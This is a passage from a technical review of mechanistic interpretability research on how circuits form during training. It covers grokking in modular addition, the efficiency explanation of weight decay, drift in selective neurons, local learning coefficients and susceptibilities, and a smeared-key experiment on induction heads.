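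$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $w$ is 51.4 degrees and the right-hand side is 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$, and the attention heads and neurons combine them. The output weights then score every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

A single wave separates the right answer only narrowly from its neighbours, so the network adds up waves of several frequencies. These are the scores for 4 + 5 with one wave and with a second that turns twice as fast:

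| Possible answer | First wave | Second wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With a modulus of 113, one wave would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right one.

Nanda and colleagues found the network's frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves and measures the strength of each. Only six frequencies were noticeable in the embedding, and the rest of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variation. The output weights of these neurons matched their frequencies. For example, the 44 neurons for one frequency contributed almost nothing to the output except that frequency's sine and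 cosine.

The researchers checked this explanation by replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the formulas, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously damaged the model's performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. This is about as complete as explanations of neural networks get. Still, no single neuron performs the addition, because dozens of neurons share each frequency.

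### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them at earlier points in training. They defined two progress measures, numbers that change steadily while a mechanism forms:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the circuit's waves at the five frequencies remain in the output scores. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone.
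- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing those waves and keeping everything else. It rises as the network relies less on memorised answers, which are spread across many frequencies, and more on the circuit.

The two measures divide training into three phases. Each step used the whole training set, so an epoch here is a single step.

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
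|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 steps while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Dating it by the jump in test accuracy would have put its start thousands of steps too late.

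*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution. Suppose that, on an unfamiliar sum, the new circuit adds 4 to the score of the right answer while the remains of memorisation add 6 to the score of a wrong one, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the first contribution rises steadily to 6 while the second falls steadily to 4, the network switches suddenly to the right answer halfway through, even though both contributions change gradually.

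Both measures depend on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network. They say they can't predict when the jump will happen, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the measures are specific to this task. Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found a second algorithm, called "pizza", in addition to the rotation or "clock" algorithm. One network can run several algorithms in parallel, so researchers need to check the mechanism before reusing a measure.

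The basic solution extends beyond transformers trained on number tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that added numbers shown as pictures.

### Why the generalising circuit wins

A network that already gets every training sum right seems to have little reason to learn another method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

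$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Larger output scores make right answers more confident, which lowers the first term, but producing them takes larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. According to Varma and colleagues, grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Memorisation comes first, and weight decay then gradually shifts the network to the other circuit.

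Which circuit weight decay favours depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store every new sum, while a generalising circuit can already compute it. Suppose memorising 1,000 sums takes weights with a total norm of 30, memorising 3,000 takes 50, and the generalising circuit always takes 40. Weight decay then favours memorisation for the smaller set and generalisation for the larger one. The two circuits are equally efficient at a critical size between 1,000 and 3,000 sums.

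To test this, the researchers trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so many real sums that almost only the generalising, trigonometric circuit remained. Memorising more examples did take larger weights, while the trigonometric circuit's weights didn't depend on the amount of data.

They also confirmed a stranger prediction, that a generalising network would stop generalising if its training continued on too few of the same sums. Its test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. As predicted, the training set size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. They then trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, apparently because neither circuit had become dominant. The theory allowed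 this outcome but didn't strictly require it, so ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory.

Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained needed some form of regularisation to grok. Varma and colleagues therefore accept that their explanation is incomplete, and they suspect that gradient descent itself biases training in a similar way to weight decay.

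### Does pretraining involve grokking?

Neither study shows that language models grok during pretraining. The efficiency theory requires one group of solutions that is learned quickly but is inefficient and another that is learned slowly but is efficient, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many kinds of circuit with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, which would spread the changes out over training. Grokking also depends on the amount of data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on enough sums, training and test loss fell together. A language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so it is less likely to start by memorising every example.

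In concurrent work, Singh and colleagues found that learning from context through induction heads later gave way to knowledge stored in the weights, unless weight decay was present. Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency could explain this, but they didn't test the idea.

The broader lesson that a mechanism can grow while the loss looks flat has better support in language models. The German neuron's connection to later neurons is one example. No one has yet built versions of restricted and excluded loss that cover most of a language model's behaviour, because that would require a similarly complete account of its circuits.

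### Class-selective neurons

The neurons of the addition network were as meaningful as their regular patterns suggested, but the class-selective neurons of image classifiers were not. Researchers measure how strongly a neuron prefers one category with the selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite category and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on buses and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. It is tempting to call this a bus detector and to assume that the network uses it to recognise buses.

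Ablation can't settle whether a network needs to learn selective neurons, because removing one may do no harm if others carry the same information. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added the average selectivity to the training loss so that they could raise or lower it across the whole network. Reducing selectivity raised the test accuracy of ResNet18, an image classifier, by more than 2 per cent. In the smaller ResNet20, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

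This left open why networks learn class-selective neurons at all. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) measured selectivity throughout the training of ResNet-50. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell over the next few without disappearing. Ablating the most selective neurons did more damage during those first epochs than later, but even during those epochs, ablating random neurons did more.

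Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity starting at different points in training. Accuracy fell if the penalty applied from the beginning, but hardly changed if it started after one epoch or later. The selective neurons in the trained network therefore do seem to be left over from an early phase of training. It is less certain that early learning depends on selectivity itself. The main experiment used a very strong penalty, which may have disrupted other parts of early learning. A much weaker penalty made little difference whenever it started.

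These findings don't hold in the last group of layers, where selectivity stayed high and ablating selective neurons remained harmful throughout training, as one would expect so close to the output. Ranadive and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over to language models.

### The weights behind word pairs

In language models, researchers can also look below the level of neurons and select individual weights. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the smallest set of weights that could make bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token. They froze the model and trained a mask $M$ with one value between 0 and 1 for each weight, minimising

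$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\ \text{model}_M\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

The first term rewards a match with the bigram probabilities, and the second penalises keeping many weights. The search pushed the mask values towards 0 or 1, so that each weight was either in or out of the subnetwork.

About 10 million weights were enough to match the bigram losses almost as closely as possible, whatever the model's size. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17 per cent of the non-embedding weights had a correlation of 0.959 with those losses. Such subnetworks can therefore make bigram predictions on their own, and removing them from trained models badly damaged the models' predictions.

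The subnetwork in Pythia-1B kept improving until about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's bigram peak. So a model can keep developing a simple mechanism after its behaviour has become more complex. The best subnetwork of 500,000 weights had an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly reused those weights for subtler predictions.

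At every checkpoint, including step 0, before any training, the first MLP block contained more of the subnetwork than any other part of the model. Choosing among millions of random weights is itself a form of training, so a search can find a working subnetwork that the model never learned. The match was worse at step 0, and ablating the subnetwork damaged trained models, which shows that it matters in them. But its location alone is weak evidence about what training did.

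### Which examples changed the neuron?

Checkpoints show that a neuron's weights changed but not which training examples changed them. In plain gradient descent, researchers can calculate this because each update is an average over the $n$ examples in the batch:

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla L(x_j; w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each term of the sum is one example's share of the change.

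Researchers have tried this on small three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia text. They recorded each example's share of the weight changes, kept the largest changes and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples responsible. The weights of one neuron in the last layer changed sharply on examples containing "war". The researchers then ablated the neuron and looked at cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after. The prediction changed in 56 per cent of them, typically to "war", so the neuron had been suppressing the word. Its activations on "war" were unremarkable, so the researchers couldn't have found this role from activations alone.

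Predictions of "film" changed just as often, although the gradients had not identified that word, so the result is less specific than it appears. The method mostly failed in the first layer. Ablating one neuron there changed predictions involving 330 different tokens, only eight of which the gradients had identified.

Scaling up would also be difficult. The recordings took 882 gigabytes for a model with fewer than a million weights outside its embeddings. Large language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients and carry part of each gradient over to later steps, so an update is not simply the sum of contributions from the current examples.

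### Neurons over a whole pretraining run

Only a few studies follow individual neurons through the pretraining of a language model, and most are recent. The most detailed, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), covers OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly on program code, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Wilam studied 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for". At each of 35 checkpoints, Wilam defined the carriers of an element as the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most to it, or 7,373 out of 147,456.

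Wilam predicted that most of these sets would eventually settle, but none did. To measure noise, Wilam identified carriers at a single trained checkpoint using two batches of prompts built to the same design. The two resulting sets overlapped by 84 per cent, so noise alone produces an apparent turnover of about 16 per cent. Even near the end of training, turnover over 20,000 to 30,000 steps exceeded this level by about 30 percentage points. Wilam also added artificial settling points to the data, and the test detected abrupt ones about 99 per cent of the time. Measurement failure is therefore unlikely to explain why none of the sets settled.

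Behaviour was much more stable. For 16 pieces of Python, the grammar constrains the next token closely enough to test the model's predictions. The loss on these had mostly stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4 per cent of the way through. The table gives the extra loss from removing the current carriers, compared with removing an equally large random set:

| Tokens seen | Median extra loss (nats) | 95% interval |
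|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |

Wilam concludes that the model's reliance on its carriers grew until the end. The evidence for growth since the first checkpoint is fairly convincing, but the last two intervals overlap so much that the later growth is uncertain.

The neurons identified as carriers at 84 billion tokens had largely lost their importance by the end of training. Only 14 per cent of them were still carriers, and Wilam couldn't distinguish the effect of removing the whole early set from that of removing random neurons. A researcher who chose neurons at an early checkpoint and followed only those would conclude that the model had lost an ability it still had.

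The turnover isn't completely random. Of the neurons that left a set, 57 per cent later returned to it, compared with 17 per cent of similar neurons outside it. Each piece of Python seems to have a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and the model uses a changing selection of them. The selection may change because OpenCoder trained at a constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving. When the rate fell in a separate branch of training, turnover slowed for all 169 pieces, but the training data changed at the same time, so either could be the cause.

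The most important neurons change during training in other models too. Wilam cites work by Wang and colleagues on facts in a model with 7 billion parameters, where which neurons were in the most important 1 per cent kept changing. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the importance of neurons inside OLMoE's experts, its alternative MLP blocks, at different checkpoints. The correlation was 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints but only 0.34 between the first and last, because small changes had added up. The importance of whole experts changed much less.

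Some groups of neurons are more stable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that, among neurons that behave alike in models trained from different seeds, more kept this property later in training than earlier. This is consistent with Wilam, because a small group of unusual neurons can persist while most of the neurons that respond to a given piece of Python do so only temporarily. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) found that last-layer neurons that help models predict rare tokens specialised gradually.

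Such studies are scarce for several reasons. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Mixed neurons have also led many researchers to study features instead. *TopK Language Models* (2025) tries to avoid that choice with an architecture in which only a few entries of each hidden vector are active at a time. Researchers can then follow an entry by its number, as they would a neuron. One entry gradually came to respond to the word "work" in nearly all layers. However, this method works only for models built that way.

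The last obstacle is the number of neurons. Ablating each of OpenCoder's neurons individually at Wilam's 35 checkpoints would take about 5.2 million ablations, each over a full set of test prompts. Removing thousands of neurons together, as Wilam did, takes far less compute, but it measures the importance of the whole set, not of each neuron.

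## Can a change be found without knowing what to look for?

Hand-written scores for attention heads and progress measures such as restricted loss work only when researchers know which mechanism to expect. With other methods, researchers reduce each checkpoint to a few numbers that aren't specific to any mechanism, then look for unusual changes in those numbers during training. POLCA does something similar for groups of tokens, while the methods in this section mostly start from the whole model. After finding a change, researchers still have to work out what changed in the model.

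### The path of a model's outputs

Suppose a model's loss on two tokens falls like this:

| Checkpoint | Loss on token 1 | Loss on token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average loss of the two tokens falls by 1 nat from each checkpoint to the next, so the loss curve is a straight line. But on a plot of one token's loss against the other's, the path makes a right-angle turn at checkpoint 3, where the model stops improving on one token and starts improving on the other.

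With thousands of tokens there are too many axes to plot, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions of greatest variation. With PCA, Olsson and colleagues saw their models' paths turn during the induction window without using any score for induction heads.

A bend in a PCA plot isn't always meaningful. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that PCA turns even a high-dimensional random walk into smooth, looping curves, with about 61 per cent of the variance along the first component. The turn that Olsson and colleagues found is more convincing because it didn't appear in their one-layer models.

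### Hidden states of a training run

In 2023, Hu and colleagues divided training into stages using summary statistics, such as the norm, mean and variance of the weights. They computed these throughout many runs with different seeds and fitted a hidden Markov model to the results. In such a model, a run is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics, and moves between them with fixed probabilities.

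Hu and colleagues used hidden Markov models to find "detour" states, which only some training runs entered and which slowed convergence. Van der Wal and colleagues used the same kind of model to spot two outlier runs of Pythia-410M. The method takes little compute and is useful for comparing runs, but it is a poor way to find circuits, because the norm of the weights can change with the learning rate or weight decay, and a new state doesn't show which part of the network changed.

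### How fast the good weights run out

The local learning coefficient (LLC) has a stronger theoretical basis. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions.

For a model with one weight, $w$, whose loss is lowest at $w = 0$, we can measure the width of the range of weights whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum. If the loss is $w^2$, the range runs from $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. If it is $w^4$, the range runs from $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ to $\epsilon^{1/4}$.

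| Tolerance | Width for $w^2$ | Width for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 10, which is $100^{1/2}$, and the second by a factor of 3.2, which is $100^{1/4}$. The exponent is the LLC, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. With many weights, the width becomes a volume:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

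where $\lambda$ is the LLC and $c$ is a constant. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor.)

A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, changes in $u$ and $v$ can cancel out, so the LLC is 1/2 even though there are two weights. The LLC is a rough count of how many independent ways the data constrain the weights, and a higher value means a more complex solution. It doesn't measure how steep the loss is. A loss of $100w^2$ is much steeper than $w^2$, but the range of $w$ that keeps the loss below a threshold is 10 times narrower at every threshold, so the LLC is still 1/2.

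The theory also gives a reason to expect stages. In Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible weights instead of following one path, the solution with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability:

$$F_n \approx n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\ell$ is the solution's loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 25. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 135 and 223, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000, they are about 1,046 and 730, so the complex one wins. The switch comes at about 3,200 examples and is abrupt.

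### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute this volume for a language model, so researchers sample weights near the checkpoint and see how much worse they are. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

where $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $\ell_n$ is the loss on a dataset and $n\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss. The average is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

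$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The $\gamma$ term keeps the draws near the checkpoint. Without it, the average loss of the draws is $1/(2n\beta)$ for a loss of $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

To draw the weights, researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

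1. Start from the checkpoint's weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch, move a little way downhill, and move slightly back towards the checkpoint.
3. Add random noise to every weight and record the loss.
4. Repeat, then average the recorded losses over several independent chains.

For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with a step size of 0.001, batches of 100 texts, $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$. If the loss didn't constrain a weight at all, this $\gamma$ would let it vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. They reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. Computing the whole curve took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

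### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues applied this to a model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks. They smoothed the LLC curve and treated each plateau as a boundary between stages. Then they searched for changes in behaviour and structure that matched the stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
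| 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learned common longer sequences and began to use position |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The model trained on about 100,000 tokens per step, so the fourth stage ran from roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens. That range overlaps the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues found in their small models.

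The heads of the future induction circuit began to compose during the second stage, before their attention patterns took shape. This doesn't fit the rule of thumb that a circuit's parts form first and connect later. The researchers measured composition by how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. The overlap suggests that the connection started early, but it doesn't show that the later head was already using the signal.

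The researchers also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to predict the outputs of linear functions from examples in its context. In the fourth stage of training, the loss fell by only 0.05 while the LLC fell by 44.1. Many weights in the layers that rescale the vectors went to zero during this stage, which left the output insensitive to many other parameters. This is the best evidence in the study that the LLC can reveal a change that barely shows in the loss curve. Curvature measures did not detect three of this model's four stage boundaries.

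### One head, or one kind of text

An LLC for the whole model doesn't show where a change took place. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore restricts the LLC in two ways, which can be combined. In the weight-refined version, the sampler changes only one head's weights. In the data-refined version, the sampler uses the loss on a different kind of text, such as program code.

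They computed weight-refined curves for all 16 heads of the same small language model. An algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions: previous-token, current-token, induction and multigram (common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps). In the second layer, heads with higher LLCs tended to have memorised more multigrams, while heads that followed simple rules, such as induction, had lower LLCs.

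The model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC at the end of training. When measured on code, however, one had a clearly higher LLC than the other, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and inspected the tokens whose loss rose most. The examples for the head with the higher LLC on code contained more punctuation and special characters, as predicted.

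The researchers also used refined LLCs to find a circuit that nobody had described before. They reasoned that a two-layer model might at first memorise simple multigrams in each layer separately, then combine the layers to predict harder ones. To look for this, they computed the LLC on text with the statistics of a one-layer model's predictions. From about the third stage, several first-layer multigram heads became less important for these simple patterns, although ablation showed they were still involved in multigrams.

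One second-layer head specialised in matching brackets. The researchers used path patching to ablate the first-layer multigram heads only as inputs to this head. Late in training, the ablation raised the loss on nested brackets, but by the end of training it had little effect on brackets that weren't nested. The weights of the two groups of heads also began to overlap more during the fourth stage. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first-layer heads had stopped handling some simple multigrams and begun to support the second-layer heads, and they call the combination the multigram circuit.

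The researchers used the LLC curves to decide where to look, but the evidence for the circuit comes mostly from ablation and patching. Ablation alone might have been enough for some of their other results. Ablation curves distinguished many of the same head types and generally took less computing time, although they separated one of the induction heads less clearly.

### Susceptibilities

Since 2025, much of the same group has worked on a measure that combines heads and data. The susceptibility of a head $C$ to a token $y$ in context $x$ is

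$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only the head's weights change, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance comes from the same kind of sampling as the LLC.

In a simplified example, four random changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The loss on "leys" after "The Durs" exceeds the average loss by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the same four cases. The covariance is 0.025, and the susceptibility is its negative, −0.025. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because damage to the head raises the loss on this token more than on most. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

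Each token in context has a list of susceptibilities, one per head. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied PCA to these lists in the 3-million-parameter model. The strongest pattern reflected the division of text into words, and another separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the lists through training. They used UMAP, which maps points in many dimensions to two or three, and coloured each token by type. At step 900 the types were mostly mixed together. Susceptibilities changed quickly between steps 900 and 9,000, and tokens that induction could predict gradually separated from the others as the induction circuit formed. A group of spaces and line breaks also split off from the main body, which the researchers hadn't expected. They call it the "spacing fin" and connect it with counting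 spaces.

UMAP can distort distances between groups and make uneven data look evenly spread. The researchers therefore relied on large-scale features of the maps and also plotted average susceptibilities for each type of token. Three more seeds gave similar maps.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to group 780,000 tokens in context from Pythia-14M. The algorithm found 510 interpretable clusters, such as exponents in mathematics or commas in lists of email addresses. Half of them matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The matches are useful support from a different method, but these results describe fully trained models.

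The largest model for which these researchers have computed susceptibilities appears to be a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. (A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores.) In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to weight some training examples more than others, which made the model less biased towards long and heavily formatted answers. The same weighting worked on a 27-billion-parameter model without recomputing the susceptibilities. However, the study didn't follow the formation of a circuit from checkpoint to checkpoint.

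### How far the sampler may wander

LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings. Hoogland and colleagues show that the estimate can explode if the gradient term is too large, fail to settle if the steps are too small, and turn negative if $\gamma$ is too weak to keep the chain from moving to weights with lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau.

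They reply that, once these choices are fixed, the procedure finds stages without further human judgement. All five seeds of the language model had the first four stages, but in three of them the last stage split into two. In their study of refined LLCs, Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that LLC values are accurate for a transformer, but they have reason to trust the ranking of the heads by LLC.

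A more basic worry is that the sampler's estimate may describe a much wider region than the word "local" suggests. With $n\beta = 21.7$, an LLC of 100, roughly the level of the language model's curves, means that the sampled weights have 4.6 nats more loss than the checkpoint. The model's loss fell by only about 4.5 nats during all of training, so near the end, the sampled models would predict about as badly as an untrained one.

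In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found the same problem in Pythia-1B. Standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made $\gamma$ strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the $\gamma$ term. They therefore drew weights from a region where predictions stayed almost the same.

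They compared the results with a circuit of 26 heads and MLP blocks for closing brackets, which they had identified by interventions alone. In the final model, LLC estimates ranked all 144 heads and MLP blocks in much the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, for which they hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

The results across all 154 checkpoints are less encouraging for dating circuits this way. Ji and colleagues estimated how many directions the data constrained in each component, a quantity similar to the LLC. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. A circuit component can become more important because the loss gets steeper along directions that already mattered. For example,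 changing the loss from $w^2$ to $100w^2$ makes it steeper but leaves the LLC at 1/2.

A simpler measure of total curvature did better, with a correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high (0.50) when the researchers replaced each component's ablation effects with the median for the whole model, so the measure mostly followed a general trend. The far-wandering sampler's estimates tracked when the model learned how far back the last unclosed bracket was, which none of the local measures did. However, these wider estimates are harder to interpret than local ones.

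### Weights that are still moving

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in training is rarely at one. Suppose the loss is $w^2$ but training has only reached $w = 1$. With $n\beta = 21.7$ and no $\gamma$ term, the sampler moves to the minimum and the estimate is −21.2 instead of 0.5. With $\gamma = 100$, the estimate is still −11.0. In a large model, positive contributions from other directions could hide such errors.

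Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that earlier work recovered known LLCs from trained weights that may not have been exact minima, and that their own estimates were stable throughout training when $\gamma$ was large enough. They suggest that the estimator might be measuring the LLC of some other function, for which the current weights are a minimum, but leave this open. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as a separate Bayesian model. This makes the measurement easier to define, but doesn't show that training follows the Bayesian theory.

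It is also unsettled whether the Bayesian theory applies to ordinary training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to stages in ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory can predict which solutions gradient descent selects. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) concedes that training may not find the weights that the theory considers most probable, but argues that the theory has still usefully guided experiments. That is a reasonable defence of the LLC as a measuring tool, but it doesn't justify using the free-energy formula to explain why a particular circuit formed when it did. This use is especially hard to justify because the LLC rises in the usual account of transitions but falls in some of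 the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found.

### Stages explained afterwards

Hoogland and colleagues mostly matched stages to changes that researchers already knew about, such as bigrams and induction heads. Many measurements change during training, so some would probably line up with almost any set of stage boundaries. The fifth stage had the opposite problem, since they found no significant change to match it.

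They reply that the LLC's advantage is that it can detect a change before anyone understands the mechanism, and that someone always has to interpret the change afterwards. They don't claim that their list of changes is complete or that other models will go through the same stages.

The induction head that specialised in code is better evidence than the five stages, because the prediction came before the ablation that tested it. Researchers could test the stages in the same way by computing the LLC curve of a new model and publishing the stage boundaries before anyone measures its heads. Even a successful test would show only that the LLC and the circuit change together, and Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal connection has not yet been established.

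## How can one show what caused a circuit to form?

To find out what causes a circuit to form, researchers have to change the training run and see what happens to the circuit. They can alter the architecture, the loss, the activations or the data.

### Why timing and ablation are not enough

More than 75 per cent of the final in-context learning in Olsson and colleagues' models appeared in the window when induction heads formed. Induction heads may not account for that whole share, because other mechanisms may have appeared in the same window if that is when the layers learned to work together.

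Even when one change closely precedes another during training, the two may not correlate across separate runs. In BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, some attention heads learn to attend to grammatically related words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that this attention pattern appeared just before the model's grammar improved. Across random seeds, however, the pattern's strength did not correlate with the model's abilities.

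Ablating a component of a finished model shows whether the model depends on it now, not whether the model needed it to learn. A head could be essential for learning a skill but redundant afterwards, in which case ablating it would show no effect. Ablation can also make a component seem more important to learning than it was. Chen and colleagues compare some structures to the human tailbone. They may be left over from early training but so entangled with the rest of the network that removing them does harm, even if the network could have learned equally well without them.

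### Making induction possible in one layer

The keys in an ordinary one-layer transformer lack the information about previous tokens that induction requires. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to supply it. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

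Each head learns its own $\alpha$ during training, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.4 and the text is A B C A B, the key at C is 40 per cent C's original key and 60 per cent B's. A query for B then matches C's position with a strength of 0.6 and B's position with a strength of 0.4, so the head attends mainly to C, the token it should copy.

The controls were ordinary models of the same depth. With smeared keys, the one-layer model developed in-context learning, which its control lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier than their controls. A one-layer model can't combine layers, so a large improvement in the use of context doesn't require any of the other mechanisms that depend on combining them.

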